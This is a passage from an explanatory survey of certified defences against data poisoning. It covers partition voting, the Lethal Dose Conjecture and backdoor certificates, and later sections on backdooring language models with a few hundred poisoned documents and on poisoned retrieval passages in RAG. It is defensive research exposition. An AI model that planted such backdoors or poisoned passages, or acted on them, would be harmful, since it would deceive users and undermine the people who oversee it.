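No example's score can then exceed 1 in absolute value, whatever the labels are. Raising any weight αᵢ towards C therefore never worsens the learner's objective, so the learner can set every weight to C. The weights no longer depend on the labels, and the prediction is the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ).

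Let aᵢ be the amount that example i adds in favour of the current prediction, and let S be the sum of these amounts. Flipping label i changes aᵢ to −aᵢ and lowers the sum by 2aᵢ. The smallest attack therefore flips the labels with the largest aᵢ until their total exceeds S/2. If the amounts are 5, 4, 3, 1, −1 and −1, then S = 11. One flip lowers the sum to 1, and a second lowers it to −7, which changes the prediction, so the certified radius is one. Apart from calculating the kernel, most of the computation is sorting the training examples. A similar procedure gives the exact radius when there are more than two labels.

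Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that this classifier is a form of weighted nearest neighbours. Like other forms, it is easy to certify because each flip changes one vote of known size. If the network trains with a squared-error loss instead, the prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the labels for any C. But calculating those weights requires the kernel for every pair of training examples, so MNIST-1-7 is the only dataset on which they tried this version without splitting the data.

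With small C, a single model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made some correct predictions that provably survive up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Plain voting with 1,000 base models cannot certify more than 500 flips. The same calculations can supply the flip counts for voting ensembles.

A small C can reduce accuracy, because it stops the learner from giving more weight to the most informative examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive on CIFAR-10. The infinitely wide network in that test had one hidden layer and no non-linear step, so it was equivalent to a linear classifier on its inputs. Those inputs were features from a network that had already learned from the images without labels.

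Real networks have finite width, so their scores differ from those of the kernel machine. If w is the width of the narrowest layer, the difference is at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing the width from 10,000 to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about seven. The certificate is likely to hold for a wide real network too if the score of x stays far from zero under every allowed set of flips, but the network may give the other label if the score comes close to zero. The company can check a counterexample more easily, by retraining its actual network on the flipped labels and seeing whether the prediction changes.

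## What does a certificate assume about the attacker, and what does it leave out?

Every certificate holds only for an attacker who stays within stated limits, and its size depends heavily on those limits. On MNIST-1-7, Levine and Feizi certified every correct prediction against 5,952 label flips, almost half of the 13,007 labels, but the same certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts even one image.

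### Why almost half the labels can be wrong

The MNIST-1-7 classifier groups each image with the closer of two average images, which it computes without labels. It uses the labels only for a majority vote on which group is which digit, and the correct assignment gets 12,456 votes to 551.

After 5,952 flips, the vote is still 6,504 to 6,503 for the right answer. One more flip reverses the vote, so every test image gets the opposite label and accuracy drops from 95.5% to 4.5%. All the images have the same radius because they all depend on the same vote.

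Each flip changes only one vote because the two average images stay where they are, but an inserted image moves them. If a test image lies near the border between the groups, a small shift in the averages can put it in the other group, and then all the votes that decide its label change at once. An attacker could also insert enough all-white images to form a group of their own. The ones and sevens would then share the other group and get the same label, so about half the predictions would be wrong. The proof gives no lower limit on how many inserted images this would take, because it assumes that the attacker cannot add or change images.

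That assumption fails for the company with the malware detector, whose customers submit the files.

### A budget that nobody observes

A company can calculate a certified radius ρ from the votes without knowing anything about the attacker. To conclude that a prediction is safe, it also has to assume that the attacker made no more than ρ changes, and it can't observe how many were made.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) gives two cases where nothing limits the number of samples an attacker can insert. If a company scrapes its data from the internet, an attacker can always post more. If users contribute the data, one attacker can pose as many users. A company can set a limit by controlling who contributes, but a certificate may still cover very few dishonest contributors. For example, if the company accepts at most five files from each verified customer, a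 certificate for nine insertions covers only one dishonest customer, because two could insert ten files.

The budget must also cover all attackers combined. If ten people each insert 20 files to get ten different programs past the detector, the training set contains 200 poisoned files, and a certificate for 20 poisoned files does not apply to any of the ten programs.

Partition voting can still help against attacks that far exceed its certified budget, but how much it helps depends on the attack. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1.28 million small photographs. They pasted a black square into some training images, gave those images one chosen label, and measured how often the square made the model give that label to new images. With 16 models, no certificate can cover more than eight changes. With 32 poisoned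 images, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against 16 models and 70% against a single model. With 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeded 99% of the time against both. When the square was only one pixel wide, the attack with 1,281 images succeeded 67% of the time against the single model and less than 1% against the 16 models.

### Encoders trained on other data

Many of the largest certificates rely on an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of informative numbers before the certified learner uses it. Levine and Feizi trained theirs on the training images, but companies often download an encoder that someone else trained on public data. The budget n then counts only changes to the company's own training set, and anything an attacker planted in the encoder's data is outside the neighbourhood. If an attacker got the encoder to give any program containing a certain string the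 same numbers as a harmless program, every base model would receive those numbers. The vote for "harmless" could then be unanimous, which would give the largest certificate the method allows.

### Seeds, data order and settings

A certificate compares runs of the same learner on different datasets. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, starting parameters, data and training settings, so the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping them secret. But the training settings have to be the same in every run. If training goes badly on the poisoned files, the engineers might lower the learning rate and start again. They would have kept the original rate on the clean files, so the proof doesn't cover the detector those files would have produced.

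The order of the data can cause a similar problem. When Abstract Gradient Training allows for a missing file, it leaves that file's batch one file short. Ordinary software would fill the gap with the next file, changing every later batch. Assigning files to batches by a hash of their contents would avoid this.

Partition voting uses a hash, which an attacker may try to exploit. In their study of the method, Wang and Feizi say researchers often wrongly assume that an attacker can easily aim poison at a particular base model by adjusting an image's pixel sum. They replace the plain sum with randomly weighted sums modulo a large prime. The certificate is valid with either hash, but the weighted version is harder to manipulate. It also makes it faster to sort the images into a fixed order, because the chance that any two of the 1.28 million images have the same hash values is about 10⁻¹⁷.

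Preprocessing can undermine the proof. Suppose the company divides every file's size by the largest size in the training set. An attacker who submits one enormous file shrinks that feature to almost zero for every other file, in every part of the data, so one insertion can change every vote. The company could instead divide by a constant chosen in advance, or calculate the scaling separately for each part, as Levine and Feizi did for pixel values.

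Choosing a model creates the same risk. If the company trains ensembles with 50 and 250 models and keeps the one that does better on held-out customer files, a few poisoned files could determine which one it keeps. Li and colleagues avoided this for nearest neighbours by making the choice of K part of the learner. A company that doesn't do this has to choose using data it trusts, or before it sees the submitted files.

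### Separate attacks and shared attacks

Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against each test input separately, so it understates robustness to a single attack on all of them. The gap was large in the graph-network tests of Sabanayagam and colleagues, where no prediction withstood four flips chosen to change it alone, but more than 40% withstood the worst set of four flips shared across all predictions. Because the proofs were exact, the whole difference came from whether the budget applied to each input separately or to all of them together. The joint certificates of Chen and colleagues recover part of this difference for voting ensembles.

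On MNIST-1-7 there is almost no difference, because the flips that reverse one prediction reverse all of them. The separate count is also the right one when an attacker only wants to get one program past the malware detector.

### A trigger in the test input

Partition voting gives some protection against backdoor attacks, which combine poisoned training data with a trigger in the test input. The company can certify the label of a program that contains a trigger, which shows that a detector trained on clean data would have given the program the same label. As Wang and Feizi note in the same study, this defeats the backdoor only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. If adding text from a harmless program fools even a detector trained on clean data, the certified label is wrong.

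A stronger guarantee covers both changes together. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, require that

L(T′)(x′) = L(T)(x)

for every training set T′ within the training budget and every input x′ within a set distance of x. They point out that some earlier certificates against backdoors do not cover both changes at once.

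Rose and Oprea certify this property for an attacker with four limits: how many training examples change, how far each input moves, how much each label changes and how far the test input moves. Their learner draws a random sample of the training data, adds random noise to the sample and to the test input, then trains a model and makes a prediction. The final label is the one this procedure gives most often.

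Certifying the label requires a bound on how much the attack can change the probabilities of the possible noisy samples and test inputs. The bound uses an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest is total variation, D, the largest change in the probability of any event. An attack can lower the winning label's probability by at most D and raise a rival's by at most D, so the label can't change if the winner leads by more than 2D.

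For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

D ≤ Σⱼ P(j) · (2Φ(dⱼ / 2σ) − 1), where dⱼ = √(j·ε² + t²).

P(j) is the probability that a sample contains j altered examples, ε is the furthest a training input can move, and t is the furthest the test input can move. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose each sample has 50 examples, the attacker alters 1% of the training set, and ε is half of σ. About 61% of samples then contain no altered example. Without a trigger, these samples add nothing to D, and the winner needs a lead of 17 percentage points. If the attacker can also move the test input by half of σ, these samples add to D too, and the required lead rises to 47 points. Certificates based on other f-divergences can require smaller leads.

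Rose and Oprea tested this on MNIST-1-7 with an attacker who could move training and test images by a distance of 1 but couldn't change labels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With 2% of the training images altered, certified accuracy was still above 45%. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%.

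A large, visible patch would move the image much further than this. The advantage of limiting changes also disappears quickly as the limit grows. On the full MNIST set, without a trigger, limiting each training image to a distance of 2 gave almost the same certificates as no limit. The method also requires a lot of computation, with 10,000 models for MNIST, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

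Rose and Oprea's framework doesn't cover inserted files, but Saxena and colleagues combine partition voting with noise on the test input, which does. If the attacker inserts n files and there are k parts, then

D ≤ n/k + (1 − n/k) · Dₜ,

where Dₜ is the change due to the trigger alone. With 1,000 parts and 50 inserted files, the winner needs a lead of 10 points without a trigger and 47.5 points with a trigger of half of σ. The company has to train the models only once, because the noise affects only the test input.

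But a small distance may be a poor description of the changes an attacker can make to a program. An attacker can often add megabytes of unused data without changing what the program does. If this changes the detector's features a lot, the certificate doesn't apply.

### Limiting time instead of the number of files

An attacker may be able to submit any number of files but can't backdate their timestamps. Wang and Feizi therefore limit when the attacker was active, but not how many changes the attacker made. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

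Temporal Aggregation trains a new model each period, such as each month, and predicts by a vote of the latest k models. If each model learns from one month of data, an attack that began m months ago can affect only the latest m models. The prediction is certified if, among the older models, the winner leads every rival by at least m votes, or by at least m + 1 where the rival would win a tie.

Suppose 24 monthly models vote 20 to 4 that a program is malicious, and malicious wins ties. If the four dissenting models are the oldest, the certificate covers attacks that began up to eight months ago. If they are the newest, it covers attacks that began up to 12 months ago, because four of the 12 models the attacker could have influenced already dissent. If the certificate instead limits how long an attack lasted, the proof has to cover attacks at any time in the past, so the limit is eight months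 in both cases.

Using more data per model weakens the guarantee on attack duration. If each model learns from 12 months of data, a one-month attack can affect 12 models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. They classified each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, the vote lost little accuracy, and a sizable share of its predictions were certified against attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted 6 to 9 months. But older models can go out of date. When the training data grew from the latest month to the latest 12 months, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, although accuracy on college news rose from 42% to 57%.

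This guarantee suits the malware company if it records when each file arrives, but not if it relies on a creation date that the customer supplies. The guarantee also gives no protection against an attacker who has submitted files every month for years.

The experiment also relied on a trusted encoder, RoBERTa, which Wang and Feizi used to process the headlines. It is a language model from 2019, later than every headline in the test. The headline dates don't limit when an attacker might have influenced RoBERTa's training text.

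### Attackers who watch the model learn

Some models keep learning from new examples while people use them, so an attacker can see how the model responds and adjust the next example. If the learner is deterministic and the honest examples do not depend on the attacker, a certificate for every dataset in the neighbourhood already covers such an attacker, because the resulting dataset is in the neighbourhood however the changes were chosen. But when learning never stops, the number of poisoned examples eventually exceeds any fixed n.

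*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) limits the rate of poisoned examples instead of their total number. Each new example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who can see the whole history of the model's parameters and choose any example from an allowed set.

Their certificate limits the average loss over the long run. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss the attacker wants to raise when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after one more example. Choose any function λ that gives each θ a number, and let B be the largest value, over every θ and every allowed poisoned example, of

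ℓ(θ) + (average λ(θ′)) − λ(θ).

At each step, the loss is then at most B plus λ(θ) minus the average λ(θ′). When we add up many steps, each λ(θ′) cancels with the λ(θ) of the next step, which leaves only the first and last λ terms. If λ is bounded, the effect of these two terms on the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, so the long-run average loss is at most B for any strategy the attacker uses.

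For example, suppose a model tracks an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new number. Clean numbers are always 0, and a tenth of the numbers come from an attacker who can send anything from −1 to 1. With λ(θ) = 8.14θ², the certificate limits the average squared error to 0.018. An attacker who always sends 1 causes an average squared error of 0.0147, so the limit is fairly close to the error from a simple attack.

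Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. None of their attacks exceeded the limits. They chose the settings for telling ones from sevens by using other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines. They also applied the method to a linear model that uses features from a pretrained language model to score how helpful a chatbot's answers are, and found that poorly chosen settings could make the linear model vulnerable.

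A model with a low average loss can still fail at a particular moment. An attacker who can watch the malware detector could wait until it labels one malicious program harmless and release the program that day. The guarantee also depends on the rate of poisoning, so it fails if the attacker can submit files faster than expected while honest customers submit the usual number.

### Unchanged and wrong

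About 97 of the 2,163 test images in MNIST-1-7 fall in the wrong group and get the wrong label. They have the same certificate as the correct predictions, so no set of 5,952 label flips can correct them. Researchers can exclude them from certified accuracy because they know the true labels. A company classifying a new file doesn't know its true label and would see the same radius whether the prediction was right or wrong.

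A large enough attack can even increase the radius. If an attacker flipped the 12,456 labels that supported the right answer on MNIST-1-7, the vote for the wrong answer would be unanimous. Accuracy would be 4.5%, and every prediction would have a certified radius of 6,503 flips instead of 5,952. A company that had only the poisoned data could not detect the attack from the radius.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect if they are common enough. Suppose the company's labelling instructions classify a family of spyware as harmless, and the training set contains 2,000 files from it. Every dataset within 25 changes still contains at least 1,975 of those mistakes, so models trained on any of them may well all classify the next program in the family as harmless. They may also all give the same answer for a new type of malware that appears after training, because no dataset in the removal neighbourhood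 contains an example of it.

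## Can certificates keep up with large datasets and large models?

Partition voting with k base models can cover at most k/2 changes, so a larger certificate needs more models. Each extra model leaves less training data for the others. If a model needs m examples to classify a given input reliably, a training set of N examples is enough for N/m models, whose vote can certify at most N/(2m) changes. If the company has a million files and each model needs 10,000, it can train 100 models and certify at most 50 changes.

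With ten times as many files, the limit would be 500 changes, but that would still be 0.005% of the training set, because the share is 1/(2m) for any N.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Other defences may not be able to do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples for an accurate prediction, any learner given N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. The intuition is that if one example in m is poisoned, a random draw of m examples contains one poisoned example on average.

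The formal version concerns one input x, whose most likely label is y. Let m be the smallest training-set size at which some learner outputs y with at least a fixed probability, say 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training-set size N, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the learner no better than a random guess by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times N/m examples. Learners that ignore the data must be excluded, since nobody can poison a learner that always outputs y. Each task therefore comes with a set of plausible learners, for example those whose answers swap when two labels are swapped throughout the training set.

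Wang and colleagues prove this scaling for two simple tasks. In one, the inputs fall into separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. With 100 groups, about 69 random examples give the learner an even chance of seeing one from x's group. The attacker can pick one of the 100 labels at random and swap it with y throughout the training set. The learner is then right only as often as it would have output the picked label on clean data, which is one time in 100. The swap relabels about 2% of the examples. With ten times as many groups, the learner needs about ten times as many examples, and the attacker has to relabel only 0.2% of them.

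In the other task, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. If there are 10,000 equally common inputs, the training set needs on the order of 10,000 examples to have a good chance of containing x. The attacker only has to relabel the copies of x, about one example in 10,000.

The paper also covers classes that form round clouds of points (Gaussian distributions). Let c be the number of classes, and let Δ measure how clearly x is closer to one cloud's centre than to the next. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of c/Δ clean examples, and that changing a share of about Δ/c of the training set defeats any plausible learner. The learner may need far more than c/Δ examples, so the two results don't necessarily match. When Δ is small, it can need on the order of c/Δ², and N/m is then much smaller than the number of changes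 in their attack.

This gap matters when labels are noisy. Suppose a training set contains a million labels for the same file, 51% "malicious" and 49% "harmless". A learner that takes the majority of a random sample needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time, so N/m is about 244. But the result of a majority vote over all the labels stays the same until the attacker has flipped about 10,000 of them, which is about 40 times N/m. The conjecture allows a constant factor, but this ratio grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50. The formal statement therefore seems to fail for tasks like this one, unless the constant may depend on the task.

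### What later theory has settled

Later work has determined how much poisoning a learner can withstand in the worst case. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks with two labels and an attacker who sees the test input and then replaces a fraction η of the training set. If some rule in a known class labels every input correctly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is dη, up to a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible combination.

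Without an attack, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε examples. Setting dη equal to ε gives η = ε/d, or about 1/m, which matches the conjecture. A partition vote with about 7ηN parts achieves this, and it can also certify about ηN replacements for all but roughly an ε fraction of test inputs.

Often no rule in the class is perfect. For this case, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best possible guarantee is an error about √(dη) above that of the best rule. Only a randomised learner can achieve this guarantee, since Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the best rule's error. Clean learning takes about d/ε² examples in this setting, so the tolerable fraction is again about 1/m.

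Both results concern the hardest distribution for each class of rules, so they don't rule out a learner that does much better on an easier distribution, as the majority vote does with the 51–49 split. Nobody appears to have proved a general version of the conjecture for individual inputs. The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may therefore overestimate attacks on overall accuracy.

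### Better learners give larger certificates

If the conjecture holds for a task, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose each base model trains on m examples, and 80% of the models predict the right label while 20% predict the same wrong one. With N/m models, the right label leads by 0.6N/m votes, so the certified radius is about 0.3N/m. The conjecture implies that no defence could tolerate more than a constant times N/m poisoned examples.

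The constant can still matter in practice. For example, against label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified more using ten parts and knowledge of the models than using 1,000 parts and plain voting.

The conjecture also suggests that the way to improve partition voting is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the base models on more varied altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could train twice as many models. This roughly doubled the number of changes they could certify at a similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the number of certified changes more than tripled. The models trained for longer, with 600 or 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200.

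They applied the same reasoning to the nearest-neighbour certificates of Jia and colleagues, which had covered far more changes than partition voting. If partition voting is near-optimal, the nearest-neighbour method's advantage must come from a more data-efficient learner. So they used nearest neighbours as the base models for partition voting, on features that describe the edges in each image, and let a model abstain if it had no training image close to x. Partition voting then performed about as well as the nearest-neighbour method.

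### More than a million photographs

Wang and Feizi studied partition voting on the ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 categories.

To reduce computation, they divided the width of each layer in the base models by √k. The computation in most layers is proportional to the square of the width, so each model does about 1/k as much work per image. In theory, k narrow models together should take no longer to make a prediction than one wide model, and only 1/k as long to train, because each also sees only 1/k of the images. The actual reductions were smaller, partly because the computation in the first and last layers shrinks more slowly.

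| Models (k) | Images per model | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 52.53% | 52.53% | 0 |
| 3 | 427,056 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 32.88% | 35.92% | 1 |
| 4 | 320,292 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s | 24.02% | 32.06% | 2 |
| 7 | 183,024 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 18.56% | 25.96% | 3 |
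| 9 | 142,352 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s | 15.40% | 23.57% | 4 |
| 16 | 80,073 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 10.93% | 18.29% | 8 |

Sixteen models took a little over half as long to train as the single model, but almost six times as long to classify the test images. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Even a vote of three models was almost 17 points less accurate than the single model, and it can certify only one change.

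Even a unanimous vote of 16 models certifies a prediction against at most eight changes, or about 0.0006% of the ImageNet training set. Levine and Feizi's best CIFAR-10 ensemble had a median radius of 0.018% of its training set. Matching that share on ImageNet would mean certifying against 231 changed images, which would take at least 462 models, each trained on fewer than three photographs per category.

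The loss is smaller for less demanding tasks. The single model had the right category among its 100 best guesses for 97.03% of images, and the 16 models for 83.17%. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the largest usable k from the data-to-complexity ratio, the size of the training set divided by the number of examples a model needs to reach the target accuracy. The company could measure this by training one small model on a fraction of its files, which takes much less computation than training several whole ensembles. The estimate assumes that the vote is not much more accurate than its members. On ImageNet, voting added at most about eight points to accuracy with a single guess and about 11 with 100 guesses. On MNIST, however, models that were right only half the time produced a vote that was right 93% of the time.

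### Counts and fractions

A larger training set can support a larger certificate, but this helps only if the number of examples the attacker controls doesn't grow with it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that attackers need only a small and nearly fixed number of documents to poison a language model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

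A budget stated as a fraction can therefore be misleading. An attacker limited to 0.001% of the tokens could not insert the 250 documents into the smallest model's data, but could insert six times that many into the largest model's data. Because the attack works, no sound method could certify the ordinary 13-billion-parameter model at that budget on inputs containing the trigger.

To cover 250 inserted documents by plain voting, the company needs ⌊k/2⌋ ≥ 250, or at least 500 models. That is enough only if every model agrees and the winning label wins ties. If the winner gets 80% of the votes and one rival gets the rest, the lead of 0.6k must be at least 500, which takes about 834 models.

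The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the original.

With enough data, the base models could be larger. If training a useful model takes 10 billion tokens, five trillion tokens would be enough for 500 such models. But the company would give up a single model trained on all five trillion, which would probably be far more capable.

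### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning needs much less data, because the model has already learned the language and only has to learn a new task. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes an ensemble of 500 language models that choose which software tool to use for a request. The researchers divided 50,000 examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned one copy of a roughly billion-parameter model on each part.

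For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of the computation and made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

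As with a pretrained encoder, the certificate doesn't cover poison in the original pretraining text, which could influence all 500 models.

### Voting on free text

Choosing a tool is close to ordinary classification, because the models choose from a fixed list. A vote on free text is harder to define, because many texts can give the same answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking which mountain is the highest. Correct answers include "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest". Suppose seven unpoisoned models each word the answer differently, while three poisoned ones all write "Mount Fuji". If only identical texts count as the same vote, Mount Fuji wins by three votes to one. Grouping answers by meaning would fix this, but it requires another model to compare them, and the proof then depends on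 that model's accuracy.

Voting on one token at a time avoids the comparison, since each vote is a choice from a fixed vocabulary. But each token depends on the ones before it, so if an attacker can change the third token, the votes the company counted for the fourth no longer apply. A certificate for the first four tokens therefore has to use the smallest of their four radii.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the text gets longer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports this for ensembles of 20 models tuned on human preferences. With run-off voting, the certificates covered on average about the first eight tokens of a reply against one changed example, and about one token against nine. Every model also has to vote on each token before any can continue. Voting on whole phrases is faster but splits the votes among more possibilities.

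A certificate can cover more text if it only has to rule out a particular harmful reply. On average, it took 20 to 25 tokens of the harmful reply before one changed training example could make the ensemble continue it. With nine changed examples, it took eight or nine. If the same nine changes had to work on many prompts, the average was at least 21 tokens, but this guarantee doesn't identify which prompts are safe.

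### Poisoned documents at the time of the question

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the language model along with the question. An attacker can poison the document collection without touching the training data, so RAG certificates cover changes to the retrieved documents and assume that the model itself is sound.

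Xiang and colleagues adapt partition voting to this setting. They divide the retrieved passages into groups, get a separate answer from each group, and count how many answers contain each keyword. The language model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages. A malicious passage can add or remove at most one count per keyword, so they can bound the quality of the final answer. On a set of questions about recent news, the system was right 71% of the time and provably right under attack 38% of the time. Ordinary retrieval was right 69% of the time, with no guarantee. The tests mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten.

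This method loses information by reducing answers to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead gets an answer from each document separately and uses another model to judge which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the judging model's error rates are low enough, the chance that a malicious document is kept shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

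The theorem's conditions are hard to meet when the list of documents is short. If eight of ten documents are honest, the judge must find false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest documents. The judge used in the paper gets about 9% of cases wrong on a standard test, although that figure includes other kinds of mistake.

Two methods from 2026 work with numerical descriptions of the documents instead of comparing answers, but their theorems do not cover the final answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks at all the small combinations of retrieved texts and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of those combinations. It proves a limit on how far the attacker can move the combined description passed to the language model, but a small move could still change what the model writes. The method also needs most combinations to be free of malicious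 texts. With two malicious texts among ten, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 triples are, so the method would have to use pairs.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model, and discard the documents whose effect differs most from the majority's. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if fewer than half are poisoned and each poisoned document's effect is far enough from every honest document's. The company can't check the second condition for a new question, because it doesn't know which documents are poisoned.
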